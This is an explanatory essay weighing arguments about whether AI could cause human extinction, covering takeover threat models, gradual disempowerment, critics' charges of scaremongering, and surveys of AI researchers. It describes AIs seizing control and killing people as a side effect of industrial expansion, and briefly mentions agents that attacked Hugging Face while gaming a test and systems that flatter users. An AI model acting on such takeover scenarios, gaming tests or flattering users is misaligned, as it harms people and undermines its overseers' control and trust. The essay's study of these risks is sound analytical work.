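In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods a RAND team had thought of. A commenter on the article responded that anyone making this objection should offer a fourth. Both have a point, since the failure of three methods does not prove that every method would fail, and asserting that a superintelligence would find another is not evidence that one exists.

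The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in order to win. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI in secure control could kill the rest by any means and over any length of time, so the Observatory thinks Vermeer's team used the wrong threshold. The comparison leaves out that the German army had already invaded, and an AI would need some equivalent. It also leaves out that most of the Dutch survived the occupation. Still, if an AI could take and keep control, the isolated communities that gave Vermeer's team hope would have nobody to defend them.

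### Death as a side effect

An AI in that position might cause human extinction without ever deciding to kill anyone. People have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms and towns, usually without wishing to harm the animals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Bostrom's argument that human bodies consist of useful atoms and that people depend on many more resources nearby. It also quotes Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought an AI was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal than out of malice. Soares says in an interview with Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

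Ryan Greenblatt describes how this might happen in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Once AIs held all the power, they might build factories and power plants as fast as they could. Growth on that scale could boil the oceans, or strip the living world for energy and materials. Anyone still alive would die unless the AIs made some effort to keep them alive.

This argument is compatible with Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident, because the two describe different situations. Vermeer's team imagined an AI attacking a world that people still run, where it would have to work hard and in secret. Soares and Greenblatt start from a world in which people have already lost control. Their side-effect argument therefore gives no reason to think a takeover is more likely. It matters only to someone who already thinks that AI could take over and would then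 remake the planet.

### Reasons to spare people

Even then, AIs might have to give up very little to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people only slightly might accept that, and it could have picked up that concern in training. More speculatively, an AI might spare people because it expects to meet other powerful beings, such as aliens, who would reward it for doing so.

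A faint preference for keeping humans alive could fail to protect them for several reasons. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any that paused to protect people fell behind. Or the AI might simply never act on the preference, as people often neglect easy things they mildly want to do. Even if the preference did save human lives, it might not save much else. An AI could let the oceans boil and keep the survivors in a shelter.

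Greenblatt turns this into rough numbers, which he presents as quick notes on a very speculative subject. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would be enough at about 80%, which gives a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and works. After some adjustments, he gets a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for extinction caused by the takeover itself, for a total of about 25% if a takeover happens. He also expects about half of everyone alive to die, on average, because many futures without extinction still involve enormous numbers of deaths. Weaker AIs might kill more people than stronger ones while taking over, since it would be harder for them to make sure of winning without doing so.

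One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that such an AI would care even slightly about people at 10 to 15% at most. The reader argued that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about humans, it probably would not have taken over. On that view, most takeovers would end in extinction. The two estimates are so far apart because nobody has observed what goals an AI capable of taking over the world would have. Today's systems usually follow their instructions but sometimes recklessly ignore them, which is consistent with either estimate.

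Another hope is that people would be useful to AIs. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because it frees her time for surgery. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it implies that even a machine that is better at everything could gain by leaving some work to people. People and AIs can already talk to each other, which weakens the sceptics' common objection that people don't trade with ants, since nobody can explain a job to an ant.

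The weakness of the argument is that people's pay might not be enough to live on. Comparative advantage shows only who should do which task, as *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. There are far fewer horses now than before engines replaced them, although a horse can still pull a cart. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though the world economy is made up entirely of humans. Trade also protects people only while the stronger side respects their property, and an AI that had just seized power by force might not.

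### Losing control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose power without AIs seizing it, even if each AI did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies mostly prosper by making things people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, people would keep their votes but lose most of their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens.

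Each step in handing decisions to AI could look sensible to the person taking it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps human officers worries that an enemy using AI will act faster. The obvious remedies may create new problems. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Culture might also lose a safeguard, because beliefs that destroyed the people who held them used to tend to die out with those people, whereas AIs could keep spreading them.

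Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs in a booming economy. Businesses run by AI might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Kulveit and colleagues think this "could plausibly lead to human extinction".

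This last step is the least developed part of their case. Starving people would have to fail to reserve even a small share of the world's farmland for themselves, so they would have to have lost their political power as well as their jobs. Greenblatt's point about cost also applies here, because feeding everyone would take a tiny part of such an economy. But so does his exception for AIs caught in an industrial race, since competition drives the whole process.

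There is also little evidence so far that the process has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose influence. Voters, unions or governments might well interrupt it, especially since a slow decline would give them years to notice. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures on business, government and culture would reinforce one another and weaken people's ability to resist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a related worry that people who rely heavily on AI will lose skills and independence until whole institutions suffer. It calls such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and says researchers have no good way to measure them.

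### Whether survival is much better

Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people live comfortably. Survivors would be unable to correct a bad future, and would stay alive only as long as the machines, or the economy the machines ran, allowed it. Greenblatt likewise thinks people should act much the same now whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%, because a takeover would be terrible either way.

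That argument is persuasive if you care most about what humanity might achieve over millions of years. It is less persuasive if you care mainly about people alive today, since a long and comfortable life under machine rule would be vastly better for them than death. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether disempowerment counts as existential depends partly on which kinds of human influence one thinks matter. They add that calling it permanent requires separate evidence, since a long loss of control does not show that people could never recover it.

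The two risks can therefore vary separately. Suppose one person thinks there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover and, like Greenblatt, a 25% chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Her estimate of extinction is 10%. A second person thinks a takeover has only an 11% chance of happening but a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does, so his estimate is also about 10%. A third agrees with the first about the 40%, but the RAND study has persuaded him that the chance of extinction after a takeover is only 1%. He is as worried as she is about losing control, but his estimate of extinction is 0.4%. RAND's own publications also treat the two risks differently. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls the risk of losing control "increasingly plausible", while Vermeer's team doubts that AI could kill everyone.

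A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* told Imagining the Digital Future that humanity could lose all its power and go extinct, quickly or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not.

News reports rarely distinguish human extinction from catastrophes that leave survivors. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad "paths to catastrophe", people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, but many of the possible outcomes would leave survivors. In coverage of the survey by Grace and colleagues, the headline of The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* mentioned only extinction, though the article added "or other extremely bad outcomes". Zeff, in *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, left out the qualification and reported a 5% chance that AI would "wipe out humanity".

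## The case that extinction is a scare story

Many doubters think the idea that AGI could end humanity has spread mostly because headlines about it attract readers. They also say that films have made the danger feel likely, that companies and campaigners gain by repeating the claim, that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and that believers have made it impossible to disprove. Most of these charges concern why people believe the claim, and only the last bears directly on whether they are right to believe it.

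### Robots on film

The best-known version of the complaint about films comes from Bostrom, who takes the danger very seriously. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he supposed that people judge which futures are realistic partly by what they have seen on television and read in novels. If so, they will overestimate the likelihood of any future that makes a good story, because it feels familiar. He called this good-story bias. A war against robots has heroes, setbacks and an uncertain ending, and someone who has watched several on screen may think one is likely because it is easy to picture.

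In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky described how people treat films as evidence even when they know the films are made up. Fans of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on the day its nuclear war was due. But when he talked about building a very intelligent machine, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the film were a real precedent. He also thought that even careful stories make bad forecasts, because a novelist has to choose one sequence of events and fill in the details, while a forecaster has to consider many and admit to not knowing most of the details.

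For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel to find out how widely people in the UK had absorbed the standard stories about AI. They weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents who had heard of AI saw eight statements in random order, four meant as hopes and four as fears. For each one, they said whether they had come across it before, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. The table counts feeling scores of 1 to 3 as concern and likelihood scores of 8 to 10 as "likely".

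| AI might... | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| make us over-reliant on machines and replace people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| please us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
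| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The four most familiar statements were also the four that most people thought likely. Good-story bias would produce this pattern, but so would people hearing more about things that are more likely, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Familiarity does not fully explain the answers, because fewer people had heard about smarter weapons than about powerful computers, yet more people expected the weapons.

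There was little direct sign of Hollywood's influence. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues considered these mentions too few to support a conclusion, and people often forget where they picked up an idea. The statement about powerful computers does not mention anyone dying, so the 30% who thought it likely were not predicting extinction.

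Academic writing can be vivid too. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) reports interviews in which most of the experts traced the dominant stories about AI to science fiction. One of them added that the books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories, and that this makes their scenarios easy to talk about but doesn't make them the greatest risk. Yudkowsky is open to the same criticism. One of the three parts of his 2025 book with Soares is a story about an invented AI called Sable. By the standard he set in 2007, the story can illustrate his argument but is not evidence for it, and a reader who finishes it more frightened may be reacting to the plot rather than the reasoning.

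However, Bostrom concluded that correcting for good-story bias should make robot wars seem less likely and extinctions that would make dull films more likely, and that it might even raise the total risk. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly died out, with no warning and nobody to take its place. People rarely see that ending because it would be dull, so they may wrongly dismiss it. A planet that overheats because machines have covered it with factories is much closer to the dull kind of extinction.

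The label "science fiction" can also mislead people into dismissing an idea, because one that reminds them of a silly film sounds silly. H. G. Wells complained in 1897 that if a writer put human extinction in a story, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. A critic who calls an AI takeover science fiction still has to say which step in the argument fails.

The charge is strongest against people who rely only on a feeling. That could include experts, since anyone who uses intuition to put a probability on one of Carlsmith's premises may be influenced by films too. It does little to weaken the premises themselves, which a person could examine without ever having seen a film about robots.

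### Who gains from the fear

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks fear is good for business. In July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and suggested that some companies hoped for regulations that would favour them, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

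Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that the biggest technology companies hoped the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" would bring strict regulation, according to Business Insider. He thought some of them wanted to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. OODA Loop reported that he called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists". Strict regulation could plausibly help large companies. If every developer needs a licence and a team of auditors, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for them, but a small start-up may not be able to. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

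In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

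A month later Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations and says that a few wealthy donors connected with effective altruism have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. As evidence that the money had changed American opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is almost no evidence of the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.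 If he is right, the donors' spending on extinction risk probably doesn't explain most of the public's distrust.

The overlap between donors and companies is harder to dismiss. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded several groups that want restrictions on AI and is also a leading investor in Anthropic. In September 2026 an opinion piece in The Daily Wire used this connection to argue that an Anthropic researcher's public resignation was staged. Its main evidence was that officers of groups Tallinn had funded shared the researcher's post within fifteen minutes, but people who had campaigned on the subject for years would probably have done that anyway. The piece also asks why a company about to go public would announce that its product might kill everyone, and it accepts that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously.

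The companies cannot have invented the fear, because Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had all published on the subject before OpenAI was founded in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021. In March 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT, the British Science Association found that 36% of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). The companies may still have amplified the fear.

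Many of the people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many leading experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are independent of the industry. Russell, a university professor, has accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, and that accusation is unlikely to work as advertising for their companies. Others gave up jobs at AI companies. Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and the researcher who resigned from Anthropic will reportedly lose his shares there.

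Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that executives usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy executives did. The comparison is limited because being deadly doesn't make a cigarette more appealing, whereas an AI that could take over the world sounds capable enough to easily handle business tasks such as accounting.

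*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best. This is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction easily rouses the public, but it doesn't show whether such talk works on investors or ministers, who matter more to a company seeking money or favourable laws.

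The doubters have financial interests too. Axios points out that Huang sells more chips if AI grows quickly and governments leave it alone. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Their motives are as good a reason to discount their reassurance as Anthropic's motives are to discount its warnings.

Discounting a warning, however, should never make a person less worried than before they heard it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% and then hears a warning from a company that profits from fear. If the company would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise only to about 6.6%. If a professor with nothing to gain would give the same warning 50% of the time when the danger was real and 10% when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 21%. If the company were equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was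 real, the estimate should stay at 5%.

### Attention to present harms

Other critics worry less about profits than about distraction from the risks AI poses today. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who have put large sums into AI companies. She also questions the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn about its dangers. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, has raised similar concerns about distraction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argued that the talk encourages countries to race one another, weakens calls for regulation and lets a small group of technologists dominate the discussion.

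Critics who call extinction a scare story say it draws attention away from other harms, including misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy and the concentration of power in a few companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that nobody needs to wait ten years for an AI that kills, because AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. El Louadi thinks that fear of superintelligence makes people accept these harms as necessary to avoid something worse.

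This complaint is hard to combine with the one from Ng and Sacks. They think the fear brings too much regulation, while the *Nature* editorial says it leads to too little. Both could be partly right if companies welcome rules that would cover future machines and burden their rivals, and use those rules to put off regulation of the products they sell now. Anyone making both complaints would need to say which laws each one refers to.

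Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

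The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though they should have fallen if attention were a fixed quantity. The 0.12-point rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

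One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The effect did not appear in the June experiment, but that experiment included no Britons, so it was not an exact repeat.

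These experiments leave much of the matter open, though *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats them as having settled it. Participants could give every danger a high score, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

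Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs in politics and business that talk of extinction was a distraction. They split the critics' argument into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for machines that don't exist yet. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cited research by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, and funding for groups working on it, had held steady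 or grown.

These examples show that present harms did not disappear from politics. But the critics are asking how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction, and the examples cannot show that. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of an AI takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so their paper deserves the same caution about conflicts of interest as everyone else's.

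Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of danger and the connections between them. Sometimes they can, since a rule that makes companies report accidents might help with both. But where money or time is short, somebody will lose, and it is reasonable to ask who that will be.

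How much attention extinction deserves still depends on how likely it is. If the chance is one in a million, even one summit on the subject may be too many. Present harms might have to share the agenda if the chance is one in ten, even though those harms are real and people are already suffering from them. The complaint that extinction distracts from present harms therefore cannot show that the risk is small, because it depends on that assumption.

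### Doomsdays that never came

People have often predicted the end of the world. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, which did not happen. Scientists have made similar mistakes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. To an outsider, warnings about AI can look similar, with a small group of believers predicting catastrophe and demanding that everyone change course. Price's *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

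Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a serious argument from this resemblance in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They call the book by Yudkowsky and Soares "more theology than science" because it reasons about beings that don't exist, relies on parables and makes no predictions that anyone could check beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by an AI as a sign of alien drives, and explain good behaviour by saying that developers trained the AI to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

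They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can shape only genes, which contain very little of what a brain ends up knowing, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone raised where everybody thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will probably think so too. This is a good reason to doubt that trained systems will acquire completely unpredictable aims, but it is less reassuring when developers reward something slightly different from what they want.

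The long list of failed doomsday predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record has to be a failure. If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a danger with a 90% chance of killing everyone there, about 100 would survive. If the chance were 1%, about 990 would. Historians on every surviving planet would find that past predictions of extinction had all been wrong, and they couldn't tell from this whether their planet had faced the 90% risk or the 1% risk. Bostrom made the general point that our species' survival so far doesn't prove that humans are hard to wipe out.

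Against this reply, an inhabitant might argue that being alive suggests a safer planet, though Bostrom admits that the theory of such reasoning is very complex. The reply also doesn't apply to failed predictions of smaller disasters. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have said he was right, so his failure does count against confident forecasts of catastrophe. It counts less against a forecast that rests on a different argument, just as Miller's mistake about 1844 isn't evidence about whether an asteroid is heading for Earth.

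People who worry about AI have also made predictions that could have failed, including Carlsmith's list of early warning signs. He would have been wrong about a good deal if AI had remained narrow tools that couldn't carry out long plans, and his side has done better than the people who expected that. But a prediction helps settle an argument only where the two sides expect different things, and Barnett and colleagues never denied that AI would become powerful. They expected trouble from behaviors that systems already showed, such as flattering users and gaming tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to game a test, so the attack fits both views.

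AI systems of intermediate power could provide better evidence for deciding between the two sides. Barnett and colleagues compare these systems with Microsoft, which no one could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. They expect developers to keep finding and correcting faults at this stage, as they did between the first GPT model and GPT-5. Their case will be stronger if each new generation behaves better, even in tests it can't detect. Anthropic's newer models take harmful actions less often, which slightly supports this view. But if corrected faults keep returning in forms that are harder to find, the case for taking the risk seriously will be stronger.

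Sceptics' claims can also be wrong. In November 2025 El Louadi wrote that there had been no case in sixty years of the self-improvement Good described, and that people had made every major advance in AI. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. An Anthropic researcher quoted by The Daily Wire wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement was happening faster than the company had thought. People still set the goals and supply the computers, so the fully independent self-improvement Good described has not appeared, but progress no longer depends on human researchers alone. El Louadi also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on a popular exam for AI fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores on that exam cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to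 shrink as scores approach that limit.

The last step, from a powerful AI to the death of everyone, may remain impossible to test. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, studied the hypothesis that almost any goal, if a machine pursued it to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They took no position on whether it is true, but asked what a formal model would need to include to test the arguments for it. Their answer raised the possibility that current scientific methods could not detect the danger even if it were real. If so, those methods could not rule the danger out either.

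A claim that is hard to test can still be true, but it is hard to justify being certain about it. Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% needs much stronger support than Ord's one in ten, and the criticism from Barnett and colleagues is most effective against that level of confidence. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is just as confident in the other direction, and nobody has yet tested his safer designs on a machine more capable than its makers.

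## What surveys of AI researchers find

Two figures from surveys of AI researchers often come up in this debate. One is that researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, and the other is that only 3% of them name it as their greatest worry. Neither figure is very recent. The 5% comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the newest large survey in print, whose respondents answered in June and July 2024.

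AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers. Respondents to both surveys gave their views well before the break-ins of 2026.

### How AI Impacts ran its survey

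Grace and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues, five conferences and a journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% among working addresses. They offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent donation, because a trial had shown that offering payment brought many more replies. In the invitation, they described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention any danger.

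Each respondent saw only some of the questions, assigned at random, but nearly all answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. In the first, they assumed that HLMI would one day exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause this at any time. A quarter estimated the chance that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the other quarter estimated the chance that AI would cause it within 100 years.

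| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The averages don't show how widely researchers disagree. On the generally worded question in the first row, Kauk calculated that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

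People asked the narrower question in the second row, about losing control of AI, gave higher answers than those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. The same thing happened in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The groups were assigned at random and should have held similar opinions, so the wording probably caused the difference. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, which would fit Bostrom's good-story bias.

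Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, which could mean that researchers expect most of the danger to come within that period, or that they barely noticed the limit. The "extremely bad" item produced the lowest mean, although it covered extremely bad outcomes of any kind and told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among the possible outcomes on that item, and seeing the alternatives side by side may have lowered the highest answers.

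### One set of answers, several headlines

People can report the answers to the "extremely bad" item in very different ways. Of every 100 respondents, about 42 put the chance of this outcome below 5%, 20 put it from 5% to just under 10%, 28 from 10% to just under 25%, and 10 at 25% or more. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, that more than a third see at least a 10% chance, or that four in ten put the chance below 5%.

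Campaigners and sceptics choose different survey figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, cites the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance. That share was between 41% and 51% on the three direct questions, so a campaigner could say "half" by citing the question about control. Grey and Segerie cite the mean answer for the next 100 years as a "14.4% extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment.

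Almost two thirds of all respondents thought that both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were possible. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of the respondents how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of the whole sample gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the two majorities must overlap. Some researchers evidently think the danger is real and also that much of the public's concern comes from misunderstanding.

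### Earlier surveys

Researchers already disagreed about machine takeover in 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

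Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts does, as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked how likely various long-run outcomes would be once it existed. They got 170 replies from 549 people in four groups. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 18% overall, but it varied greatly:

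- 24% among people who attended conferences on AGI
- 18% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 8% among the 100 most-cited authors in AI
- 6% among members of the Greek association for AI

The first two groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and their members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects the views of people who chose to attend a meeting about AGI or the theory of AI. The mean for the two more technical groups alone was about 7%.

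The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at one of the conferences, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To find out whether other non-respondents shared his doubts, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and emailed them, urging them to reply. Three did, and they tended to expect HLMI earlier than the average respondent. Three people are far too few to show what non-respondents thought, and the comparison didn't cover how dangerous they expected HLMI to be.

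AI Impacts' survey rounds are easier to compare with one another because the questions have stayed nearly the same. The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed.

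This stability is surprising because researchers had changed their minds about how soon HLMI would arrive. In 2022, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that it would be feasible by 2060. In 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date moved up to 2047. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six, but the 2023 respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

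Researchers may think the danger depends little on when HLMI arrives. Or they may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Such an answer could stay the same for years whatever happened in AI, and we would learn little from it about whether the true risk was closer to 1% or 10%.

### Money and leading questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several objections to the 2023 survey. One concerns its funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer. AI Impacts has had support from other donors connected with effective altruism.

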